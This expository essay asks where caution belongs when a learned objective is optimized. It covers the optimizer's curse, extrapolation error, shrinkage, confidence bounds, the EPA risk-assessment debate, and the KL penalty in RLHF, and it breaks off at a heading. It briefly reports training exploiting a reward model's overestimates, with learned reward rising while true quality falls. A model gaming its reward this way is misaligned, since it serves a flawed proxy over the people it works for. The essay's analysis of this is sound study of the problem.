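# Where to put conservatism when a learned objective will be optimized: in the estimate or in the decision

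## Learned objectives, the optimizer's curse and the two places for conservatism

A learned objective is a function that someone estimates from data, uses in place of a true goal, and then optimizes. The practice is old. A fund manager estimates the mean and variance of each asset's return from past prices and computes the portfolio that would do best if those estimates were right. A resettlement agency predicts from past cases how likely a refugee is to find work in each city, and assigns people accordingly. More recently, companies have fitted models to human judgements of a chatbot's answers and then trained the chatbot to score well on those models.

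Each of these cases goes from data to an estimate and from the estimate to an action. Operations researchers call the simplest version estimate-then-optimize. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) defines it as fitting the model by a criterion, usually maximum likelihood, that does not depend on the cost function for the decision. The fund manager, for example, fits a model of returns first and then chooses a portfolio.

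The problem is in the second link. Estimates can be right on average across all options and still be too high on average for the option someone picks for its high estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten options are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst measures each with independent, normally distributed noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest measurement will average about 1.54, but the option it belongs to will still be worth 0. With three options the highest measurement averages 0.85, and with four it averages 1.03.

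The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in one line. Write V for the estimates and μ for the true values. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The left inequality holds because μ_j is the largest true value, and the right one holds because V_i is the largest estimate. Since V_j is unbiased, the last term averages 0, so the first term averages at least 0.

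That first term, the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, is the disappointment. It differs from regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one, μ_j − μ_i. (Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for the disappointment.) In the example with ten worthless options, the expected disappointment is 1.54 and the regret is 0, because no other choice would have turned out better. For unbiased estimates, the inequality above also implies that expected regret cannot exceed expected disappointment, since disappointment minus regret is V_i − μ_j, which averages at least 0.

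Regret appears once the options differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same noise as before, the analyst finds the best one 73% of the time, the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the expected regret is about 0.32. The 0.54 is a corrected figure. The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the whole column in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The corrected disappointment shrinks much more slowly as the options move apart. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, it is still 0.21, where the article had 0.05. Positively correlated errors make the curse milder, because a mistaken assumption that raises every estimate by the same amount does not change the ranking.

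If the noise is normal, the winner's average error grows only slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on selecting among sampled answers, uses the classical bound that the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N). With a million equally good options, the winner's average error is therefore at most 5.3 standard deviations.

The curse can also arise when there is only one option to accept or reject. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change to a system whose true effect is −e. An automatic procedure measures the effect with noise of standard deviation e and accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The measurement error averages zero over all such proposals but about 1.53e over the accepted ones, so accepted changes appear on average to gain about 0.5e when each actually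 loses e.

### Overestimates that fresh data does not remove

All of this assumed unbiased estimates. Under that assumption, the false promise, at least, is easy to expose by measuring the winner again. A second, independent measurement of the best-looking of the ten worthless options averages 0. Analysts rely on this when they split their data, choosing an option on one half and evaluating it on the other.

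Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, showed that the remedy can fail completely when the estimates come from a fitted model. In their example, the decision is a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises linearly from 0 to its maximum at a dose of 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all doses fits a straight line through the origin. The fit is excellent, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is 0.

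The error comes from misspecification rather than chance, meaning that no member of the fitted family (here, straight lines through the origin) equals the truth. A second analyst with a fresh sample would get the same line, make the same recommendation and confirm the predicted benefit. The error lies in a range of doses so narrow that it hardly affects the average fit. If the data stopped at a dose of 0.99, the line would pass through every observation exactly, but its prediction at a dose of 1 would still be slightly above the true maximum. For options outside the data, the estimate comes only from the shape of the model.

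A more flexible model does not necessarily help. Flexible models need regularization, which prevents overfitting by pulling the model towards simple answers. Bastani and colleagues point out that regularization also shrinks predictions towards zero wherever data are thin, which overestimates any option whose true value is negative. They construct a case in which the model family contains the truth and the analyst splits the data properly, but the predicted improvement can still be arbitrarily large and arbitrarily wrong.

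An optimized estimate can come out too high in two ways. Maximizing can select options whose estimates are high because of noise, or options that the data cover thinly or not at all, where the model extrapolates. The error from noise grows slowly with the number of options and shrinks with more data. Extrapolation error is not limited in this way, and more data of the same sort do not reduce it. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, reflects only noise, so subtracting it does not guard against extrapolation error. In the dose example the standard error is zero. An analyst who subtracted two standard errors from every prediction would subtract nothing and would still recommend a dose of 1.

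It is harder to say how much this matters outside constructed examples, but there are signs that it matters a good deal. Bastani and colleagues simulated a version of the refugee-matching problem in which no assignment could beat a random one. They then followed the standard method of fitting a model, optimizing against it, and using the same model to estimate the improvement. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem, made with the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%. The method would have produced similar estimates whether or not the real gains existed. They may still exist, and one of the teams has since supported its claimed gains with estimates that don't rely on a model. Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimate a model, optimize against it and report an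 improvement. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a model from the same family as the one they had optimized against, and 35 of those used the same model.

### The estimation stage and the decision stage

Conservatism here means any deliberate change that makes the chosen option depend less on estimates that may be too high. This excludes the popular correction that Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) describe in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*: adding a fixed safety margin to the predicted cost of the best-scoring decision. The margin makes the forecast less optimistic, but it is the same for every option, so it doesn't change the choice. It can therefore reduce disappointment but not regret. A correction can change the choice only if it is larger for some options than for others.

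Such a correction can be made in the estimation stage, which turns data into an estimate of the objective, or in the decision stage, which uses that estimate to choose an action or a policy. A correction belongs to the estimation stage if it would change a statistician's answer to "what is this option worth?" even when no decision follows. If it would change only how that answer is used, it belongs to the decision stage.

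*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) contains an easy case for the test. A classifier estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, and missing a case is four times as harmful as a false alarm. One design accounts for this in the decision stage. It trains the classifier to report accurate probabilities and tells the doctor to treat whenever the probability exceeds 0.2, the threshold at which the expected harms are equal. Another design accounts for it in the estimation stage, by giving errors on true cases four times the weight in training, and keeps the ordinary threshold of 0.5. A patient whose true probability is 0.3 then gets a score of 0.63. Both designs lead to treatment, but an insurer who only wanted to know the probability would get 0.3 from the first and 0.63 from the second. Gans describes this as a choice between learning and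 choosing, and argues that the two designs stop being equivalent as soon as the weights affect what the classifier learns.

Lower confidence bounds are harder to classify. Suppose option A has an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0. Ranking by the estimates favours B, while ranking by the estimate minus one standard error favours A, by 0.7 to 0.5. Whether the caution is in the estimate or in the decision depends on which number the statistician reports. If the table that goes to everyone lists B at 0.5, the caution is in the estimate, and a reader who wanted the best guess about B has lost it. If the table lists B at 1.5 with its standard error, and the committee has a rule of ranking by the lower bound, the caution is in the decision. Both procedures choose A. The test therefore classifies procedures by what they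 do to the estimate, which matters to anyone else who uses it, and doesn't show whether they make the same choice.

The other hard case is a penalty that engineers add to the reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, by trying actions and making the well-rewarded ones more likely. Engineers often subtract from each reward a penalty for straying from some earlier policy. By the test, this penalty belongs to the decision stage, although in the code it looks like a change to the objective because the training algorithm receives the reward and penalty combined into a single number. If someone asks for the value of an action with no training to follow, the reward estimate is unchanged. The penalty can't be computed, because it compares the action's probability under the earlier policy with its probability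 under the policy in training, and no policy is being trained. A penalty that depends on the action alone, such as one for an answer on which several reward estimates disagree, could be included in the reported score. If it is, it belongs to the estimation stage.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The hard case of the penalty is also the standard design in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into usable assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using written examples. They then collect human judgements of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.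 In the early recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the first step used around 10,000 examples, the reward model 33,000 prompts and the final step 31,000. By 2026 the leading models go through many more rounds, and part of their training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that no program can check, where the objective has to be learned.

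People are poor at giving an answer a score out of ten and rather better at saying which of two answers they prefer, so the data are comparisons. The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives it in its modern form. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

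σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The reward model therefore has no natural zero, and scoring a doubtful response "low" can only mean scoring it low relative to other responses to the same prompt.

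The reward model is a learned objective in the full sense, and both sources of overestimation are present. It comes from a finite number of noisy judgements, and training searches through a vast number of possible responses for those it scores highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress a further point. As the policy changes, so do the responses it produces, and with them the region in which the reward model must extrapolate. The optimizer brings about its own lack of data. (The best-known measurements are by Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 found the learned reward still rising after a better measure of quality had begun to fall.)

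The usual safeguard is to hold the policy near where it started. The starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

that is, the average of the log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses that the trained policy π produces. It is zero when the policies agree. It is large when π often gives responses that π_ref would hardly ever give, and infinite if π gives a response that π_ref never would. The reverse omission costs little: if π drops some response that π_ref used to give, that response simply no longer counts in the average. The training objective is then to maximize

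E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is a positive number that the developers set. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, the training code folds the penalty into the reward, which becomes r(x, y) − β · (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)). This is the charge from the second hard case. It contains π, and the reward model's own score stays as it was.

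If the policy could take any form whatever, the problem would have an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Rafailov and colleagues:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula reweights each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β). If the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1, the unusual answer's probability rises to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 99.96% with β = 0.1.

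If the reward model overrates a response by e, the formula multiplies that response's odds against any correctly scored one by exp(e/β). For e = 1, that factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A larger β reduces the effect of errors in the reward, but it reduces the effect of correct information by the same factor, because both enter the formula in the same way.

β can help guard against extrapolation because, in the standard recipe, the reference policy itself wrote the answers that the raters compared. A response that the reference would almost never give is therefore likely to be unlike anything a rater has judged, so distance from the reference is a rough proxy for lack of data. The proxy is weaker when the comparisons come from some other model, and β penalizes a rare answer that the reward model scores correctly as much as an equally rare one that it overrates. A more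 cautious reward model could in principle lower its scores only where it has little evidence. But it would have to detect where that is, and the dose example shows that a model can fit its data almost perfectly and give no sign of where it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues divide existing remedies in the same way. Some constrain the policy, which they say can suppress valuable improvement and obscures the question of what the objective should be. Others improve the reward model, which typically requires more data, more models or more stages of training. A developer can do some of each, but caution has drawbacks in either place, and applying it in both may add little benefit. This leaves the question of whether to put the conservatism in β or in the reward model.

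## Conservatism in the estimate, and the case against it

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate, as with the fixed safety margin above, can correct the forecast for the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen. Suppose three options are worth −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and an analyst measures each with noise of standard deviation 1. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the option with the highest measurement is the best one only half the time, and its measurement is too high by 0.78 on average. If the analyst subtracts 0.78 from all three measurements, the forecast for the chosen option will be right on average, but the analyst will still choose a wrong option half the time.

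Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the same split in simulated A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to random groups of users and keeps the better one. When the versions performed similarly, the best predictions of the winner's performance came from cross-fitting, which means choosing on one part of the data, measuring on the rest and then swapping the parts. When the versions were far apart, the plain average predicted best. The plain average also gave the lowest regret whenever the versions differed at all. Regret depends only on which version the company picks, and the plain average uses all the data to pick it. Both versions in these simulations had the same outcome variance, so with groups of equal size there was no reason to correct one version's estimate differently from the other's.

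A flat correction does matter if some option is exempt from it. A company may correct its estimates for new designs but not for its well-tested current one, and that can decide whether it switches. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias usually adds variance, so the corrected estimate may be too noisy for the company to tell whether the winner is worth deploying.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is the standard uneven correction. It pulls each noisy estimate towards a common or prior value, and pulls the noisier ones further. Suppose that, before any measurement, the analyst expects options to be worth m on average, with variance τ². If an option then measures V with noise variance s², and both distributions are normal, the best estimate of its true value is

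m + (τ² / (τ² + s²)) · (V − m).

The fraction is the weight to give the measurement. It is near 1 for a precise measurement and near 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior variance is 4. Option A measures 10 with noise variance 16, so its measurement gets a weight of 4/20 and its estimate falls to 6.0. Option B measures 8 with noise variance 1, so its measurement gets a weight of 4/5 and its estimate falls only to 7.4, which puts B ahead of A. If the two measurements were equally noisy, A would stay ahead at any noise level, because both measurements would get the same weight.

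Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy of this kind for the optimizer's curse. It works because the shrunk estimate is the option's expected true value given all the measurements, and the analyst's choice depends only on those measurements. The chosen option's true value therefore equals its shrunk estimate on average, however many options there were. The option with the highest shrunk estimate also has the highest expected value, so choosing it minimizes expected regret. It can still be the wrong choice, since in the example A is truly better than B about 24% of the time.

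All this holds if the prior is right. With a prior variance above 21.5 instead of 4, A would have kept its lead, because a high measurement is more believable when options really do vary that much. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical analysis estimates the prior from the options themselves, which works better with two hundred options than with two. At Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tried to make the method less dependent on the prior by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, based on that experiment's characteristics. They report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods give, even when the modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. Those are gains in the reported value, and it doesn't follow that Meta would have launched different products. (Fund managers shrink estimated covariances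 between assets in much the same way.)

Shrinkage is more a way to be accurate than a way to be pessimistic, and it raises estimates as readily as it lowers them. With a prior mean of 5, an option that measures 1 with noise variance 16 gets an estimate of 4.2. An untested option gets an estimate of 5, which ranks it above one that careful measurement has placed at 4. That is sensible if untested options resemble the tested ones, but not if an optimizer can reach strange options that nobody had in mind when setting the prior. Shrinkage also doesn't correct errors that come from the shape of the model, because its weights depend on the noise variance. With noise-free data, every measurement gets full weight, however badly the model extrapolates.

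### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is the estimate minus k standard errors, and ranking by it directly penalizes options with weak evidence. In the same example, the bounds are 10 − 4k for A and 8 − k for B, so B wins once k exceeds two thirds. An untested option has an unlimited standard error, so its bound falls without limit. Where shrinkage would treat such an option as average, the lower bound treats it as bad. This is pessimism in the strict sense, and some designs for cautious reward models rely on it when they lower the score of an answer on which an ensemble of models disagrees.

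Ranking options by a lower bound gives up some expected value. Suppose that after shrinkage, option C has an estimate of 8.0 with a remaining standard deviation of 2, and option B has an estimate of 7.4 with a remaining standard deviation of 0.9. Ranking by one standard deviation below the estimate selects B, by 6.5 to 6.0, and gives up 0.6 on average. Someone who trusts the prior and cares only about the average has no reason to do that. A lower bound makes sense for someone who distrusts the prior, or who would lose more from a bad outcome than they would gain from an equally good one.

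A 95% lower bound on each option also doesn't give a 95% lower bound on the winner. Suppose each of the ten worthless options in the earlier example gets a 95% lower bound, 1.645 standard errors below its measurement. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, but the highest of the ten has a 40% chance, because it is too high whenever at least one of them is. With a million such options, the best measurement lies nearly five standard errors above the truth, so its lower bound is still more than three standard errors too high. The margin has to grow with the size of the search, and an analyst who sets k without knowing how hard someone will optimize can't know whether it is large enough.

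### Correcting the value of a decision already made

Analytic bias correction leaves the individual estimates alone and asks how much the optimization itself has flattered the result. The Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) of Iyengar and colleagues does this for a cost h(x; ξ) that depends on a decision x and on a random quantity ξ, such as demand or asset returns. The decision x comes from parameters θ that someone has fitted to n observations. The average cost of the decision on those same observations is normally too low, and OIC corrects it to

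average cost − (1/n) · average of [ ∇h(ξᵢ) · IF(ξᵢ) ].

Here ∇h(ξᵢ) is the rate at which the cost on observation i changes with θ. IF(ξᵢ), the influence function, describes how giving observation i slightly more weight moves the fitted θ. The product is large when an observation has shifted the decision in a direction that makes it look good on that same observation.

For example, suppose a bakery must fix one daily quantity from ten days of records, and its cost is the square of the gap between quantity and demand. The quantity with the lowest average cost on the records is the average recorded demand. If demand has a variance of 25, the expected average cost is 22.5 on the ten recorded days and 27.5 on new days. A recorded day with demand 3 above the average raised the quantity by 0.3, which lowered that day's own cost by about 1.8, and OIC adds the 1.8 back. Over all ten days, the additions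 average 4.5 in expectation, which brings the reported cost to 27.0. The remaining error of 0.5 shrinks with the square of the number of observations.

The bakery bakes the same number of loaves as before. OIC changes a decision only when someone uses it to compare whole decision rules, because the correction tends to be larger for rules with more parameters and for rules that respond more sharply to the data. Iyengar and colleagues used it this way on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, to choose how much protection to build in against the true distribution differing from the recorded one. The plain average made the portfolios look better than they were. Five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, made them look worse than they were, since each fit had less data to learn from. OIC tracked their true performance closely enough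 to find the best amount of protection. Leaving out one observation at a time did about as well, but it requires solving a hundred more optimization problems.

The correction remains valid when the statistical model is misspecified. Iyengar and colleagues also use a variant of OIC that assumes the fitted model is correct, and the gap between the two criteria estimates how much misspecification worsens the decision. But they assume that the cost function h is known and that only ξ is uncertain. The bakery, for example, knows what a surplus loaf costs. In RLHF, developers have to estimate the function that scores the answers, and OIC offers no protection where that function extrapolates.

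### The argument for honest estimates

Shrinkage and OIC are both meant to estimate the true value, and few people would object to either in principle. A lower confidence bound is different, because anyone who reports it as the estimate is reporting a number they believe is too low. The classic objection to this practice comes from health regulation, where the estimated quantity is a harm, so the cautious estimate is an upper bound.

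*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. Its assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They assumed that the most exposed person spends a whole life outdoors at the point of highest pollution. They scaled doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimate about 13-fold for mice and sixfold for rats. They counted benign tumours along with malignant ones and used results from the most sensitive strain of animal. The officials who made the decisions usually saw only the resulting "plausible upper bound".

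Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to restore the line between risk assessment, which estimates the harm, and risk management, which decides what to do about it. Their argument has four premises:

1. One estimate serves many decisions.
2. The cautious direction is not the same in all of them.
3. Cautious assumptions compound, until nobody can tell how cautious the result is.
4. The decision-maker knows the stakes, and weighing them is the decision-maker's job.

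They concluded that assessors should report expected values and the probabilities behind them, and that any extra caution belongs in the decision. A generation later, Belzer (2012) made much the same case in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, complaining that the line between assessment and decision had become thoroughly blurred.

The fullest opposition came from Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, who first published a defence of cautious assessment in 1989. A longer defence, the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, appeared in 1994 as an appendix to a committee report on the EPA's methods. It proposed that when several scientific models are plausible, the agency should by default use the one that gives the highest risk. Another appendix, *Making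 Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, argued the opposite, and the committee could not agree on a principle.

An agency uses its risk estimates to set both priorities and limits. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that the priorities would not change if every estimate were too high by the same factor. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and the assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and an agency that acts on this may increase the total harm, particularly if banning B leads people to use A.

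Such unevenness is hard to avoid, because caution inflates the least certain estimates most. Estimates of how many lives air bags would save differed by a factor of two, while estimates of the risk from carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Using the most sensitive species reproduces the optimizer's curse, because it means taking the highest of several noisy results. The estimate therefore rises with the number of species tested, and a well-studied chemical looks more dangerous than a neglected one.

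Finkel accepts that this is a problem. The National Academies appendix recommends keeping the degree of caution roughly constant across substances and calculating additional central estimates only for ranking. It adds, correctly, that ranking by averages also produces errors. But an agency that needs one set of numbers for ranking and another for setting limits has accepted that a single cautious number won't work for both.

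Whether a high risk estimate is cautious depends on the decision it is used for. In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead in gasoline sharply. It expected 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year from cardiovascular disease. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. A high estimate of benzene's risk would be cautious in deciding whether to control benzene, but here it favoured keeping the lead. The benzene and lead estimates were also not comparable. Assessors had extrapolated the benzene risk down from doses more than 1,000 times higher, while the lead figures covered only effects that studies had found at or near existing exposures. Even the inflated benzene risk was small, at fewer than four cases a year from service stations, and the EPA adopted the rule.

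Finkel answers that the public has a settled preference between the two kinds of error and would rather spend too much money than suffer too much illness. Congress wrote that preference into law when it required an "ample margin of safety" for air pollutants. This is a good answer when the choice is between money and health, but it has little force when the choice is between two diseases, as with lead and benzene, because the preference for safety then supports both sides.

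Conservatism compounds when cautious estimates are multiplied together. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, such as emissions, exposure and potency, whose logarithms are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s. An assessor who sets every factor at its 95th percentile puts each logarithm 1.645s above its median, for a total of 8.22s. But the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √5 · s, or 2.24s, because independent errors partly cancel. The estimate is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above the median, near the 99.99th percentile. The assessor wanted a 1-in-20 chance of underestimating the risk and ended up with about 1 in 8,500. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) covers the general case, in which upper percentiles for the factors always yield a higher percentile for the product.

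The size of the exaggeration depends on s. With s = 0.5, the 95th percentile of each factor is about twice its mean, so the product of the five percentiles is about 33 times the mean risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser get 32 in their illustration, which sets each of five factors at double its expected value.

Finkel replies that this confuses how unlikely a value is with how much it matters. A lognormal factor has a long upper tail, which raises the mean more as the spread widens. At s = 3.3, which means uncertainty by a factor of about 27 in either direction, the 95th percentile of each factor equals its mean. The product of the five cautious values is still near the 99.99th percentile, but it also equals the expected risk. With any wider spread, the supposedly cautious estimate is below the mean, and each further factor lowers it relative to the mean. Household radon levels show the same effect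 more mildly. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average was about 10 picocuries per liter, though only a fifth of the homes exceeded it.

The mathematics is right, so whether Finkel's point applies depends on how uncertain the factors are. It applies to the choice between models of how risk falls with dose, which gave answers that differed hundreds- or thousands-fold. The choice of weather data for the benzene study changed the estimate by only about half, and for a factor like that, using the 95th percentile just exaggerates the risk. In any case, the reply defends reporting the mean rather than the most likely value, and Nichols and Zeckhauser want the mean too. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, they would report about 2 in 100,000, which is twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the cautious one.

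Another of Finkel's defences is weaker. He argues that 5 tumours in 50 rats is only weak evidence against a true probability several times higher than 1 in 10, just as a star batter who gets one hit in 20 attempts has not become a bad batter. But if the true probability were 3 in 10, fewer than one in a thousand such experiments would produce five or fewer tumours. We still think the batter is good because of the record from earlier seasons, which is a prior, so the comparison supports shrinkage rather than an upper bound.

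Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if people dread death from cancer more than other deaths, policy should give a cancer death more weight and leave its probability alone. Homeowners already do this when they buy fire insurance. They may pay $200 to cover a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a $100,000 house, though the expected loss is only $100, and they needn't believe that the house will burn. Inflating the probability instead is also risky in practice, because officials who learn of it will start discounting the estimates, each by their own guess.

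Finkel's best point is that the decision-maker may know the stakes, but only the assessor knows the range of plausible values, so only the assessor can say what a cautious decision would be. An official who has only central estimates can multiply them all by ten for safety, but this equal correction tightens regulation of doubtful and well-understood substances alike. It protects too much in some cases and too little in others.

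The point is an argument against reporting a single number without its uncertainty, which both sides oppose. Nichols and Zeckhauser want ranges with probabilities attached, and Finkel, in a 1989 article, proposes replacing single estimates with a full description of the uncertainty. They still disagree about the case where two incompatible theories give very different answers and no data can determine which is right. Nichols and Zeckhauser would ask experts for subjective probabilities and take the average. Finkel objects that the average may describe a world in which neither theory is true, and would keep the cautious theory until scientists agree to drop it.

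### When the estimate has one use

The argument for honest estimates is weakest when an estimate has one user and one purpose. The National Academies appendix gives the example of a traveller who asks how long the taxi to the airport will take. If each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early, the best allowance is the 90th percentile of the travel time, and a driver who quotes that figure helps the traveller. The committee agreed on another example, the quick screening of substances to decide which need no further study. Such a screen has to err on the high side because its purpose is to let nothing dangerous through.

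A reward model that developers use only to train one chatbot looks like such a case. Training always pushes toward overestimates, so the cautious direction never changes. The training algorithm uses the score as given, so it has no counterpart to the official who discounts inflated numbers. Finkel's point about the assessor also applies. If anything in the system indicates which answers are poorly supported, it is the reward model or the data behind it, whereas a developer who sets β adjusts the caution for all answers together.

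Two of the objections still apply, however. Caution can still compound, because an unusual answer may lose points in a cautious reward model and then incur the KL penalty as well. The problem of substances A and B also remains, because training ranks answers on an enormous scale and will exploit uneven caution just as it exploits uneven errors. If the reward model subtracts 2 points from an excellent answer because its style is rare, and nothing from a mediocre answer that is 1 point worse, training will favour the mediocre one. Caution helps only to the extent that it tracks the actual overestimates, and it has to track them more closely as optimization gets stronger.

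Even when a reward model's score has only one use, developers can put the caution in the training code instead of the score. The reward model outputs its uncertainty alongside its best estimate, and the training code subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty. This produces the same policy and leaves the best estimate available for other uses, such as choosing between two finished chatbots. Similarly, a taxi driver could say "usually 40 minutes, sometimes 60", which would also help a passenger deciding whether to take the train.

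## Conservatism in the decision: ambiguity sets, penalties and constraints

A passenger who hears "usually 40 minutes, sometimes 60" still has to decide when to leave. If the estimate has no safety margin built in, any caution has to enter through that decision, and the passenger needs a rule for applying it. Decision theorists have proposed rules that guard against errors in the estimate without changing it.

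### Choosing when the probabilities are in doubt

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known of these rules. The decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0, and the chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. The gamble's expected payoff is then between 3 and 7. Under the maxmin rule, the decision-maker values it at 3 and prefers a sure 4. If the range were 45% to 55%, the decision-maker would value the gamble at 4.5 and choose it over the sure 4.

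*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes this kind of preference from a stricter one. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 30% to 70%, taking the sure 4 is subjectively rational, but neither choice is objectively rational.

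The maxmin rule allows choices that no single distribution can justify. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on a fair coin to betting on red, and also to betting on black. No single distribution supports both preferences, because red and black can't both have a chance below one half. If the chance of red can be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour that pays 10 is worth 3 under the maxmin rule, and the same bet on the coin is worth 5.

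Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule by weakening an axiom of ordinary expected utility. Under that axiom, someone who prefers f to g must keep that preference when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays the same whatever happens, because other mixtures can work as hedges. For example, half a bet on red plus half a bet on black pays 5 for certain, although each bet alone is worth only 3.

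A set of distributions has a hard edge. A distribution just inside it can determine the choice, while one just outside counts for nothing. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer rule in 2001, which economists call multiplier preferences. The decision-maker has one best estimate P of the distribution of the payoff X, and imagines an opponent who can replace P with any other distribution Q but pays for the distance between them. The value of the option is

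min over Q of { E_Q[X] + θ · KL(Q ‖ P) }.

The number θ is the weight on the penalty for distorting P, so a decision-maker who trusts P sets it high. A larger θ means less caution because the penalty restrains the opponent. The KL penalty in RLHF restrains the policy instead, so a larger β means more caution.

The minimum has a closed form. Let Z = E_P[exp(−X/θ)], and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each payoff x under P by exp(−x/θ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives x = −θ log Z − θ log(Q*(x)/P(x)). Substituting this for X turns the expression in braces into

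−θ log Z + θ · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The opponent therefore does best with Q = Q*, and the option's value is

−θ · log E_P[exp(−X/θ)].

(In Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, there is a general version for penalties other than KL divergence.)

Suppose the choice is between a gamble that pays 0 or 10 at even odds and a sure 4. At θ = 5, the opponent cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 12%. This lowers the expected payoff to 1.19, and the penalty adds back 1.64, so the gamble is worth 2.83, less than the sure 4. At θ = 20, distortion is penalized more heavily, and the opponent cuts the chance only to 38%. The gamble is then worth 4.38, more than the sure 4. The preference switches at a θ of about 12. The sure 4 is worth 4 at every θ because changing the probabilities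 doesn't affect a constant payoff. By the test from the first section, this caution belongs to the decision stage, because the gamble's reported average payoff is 5 at every θ.

### Distributionally robust optimization

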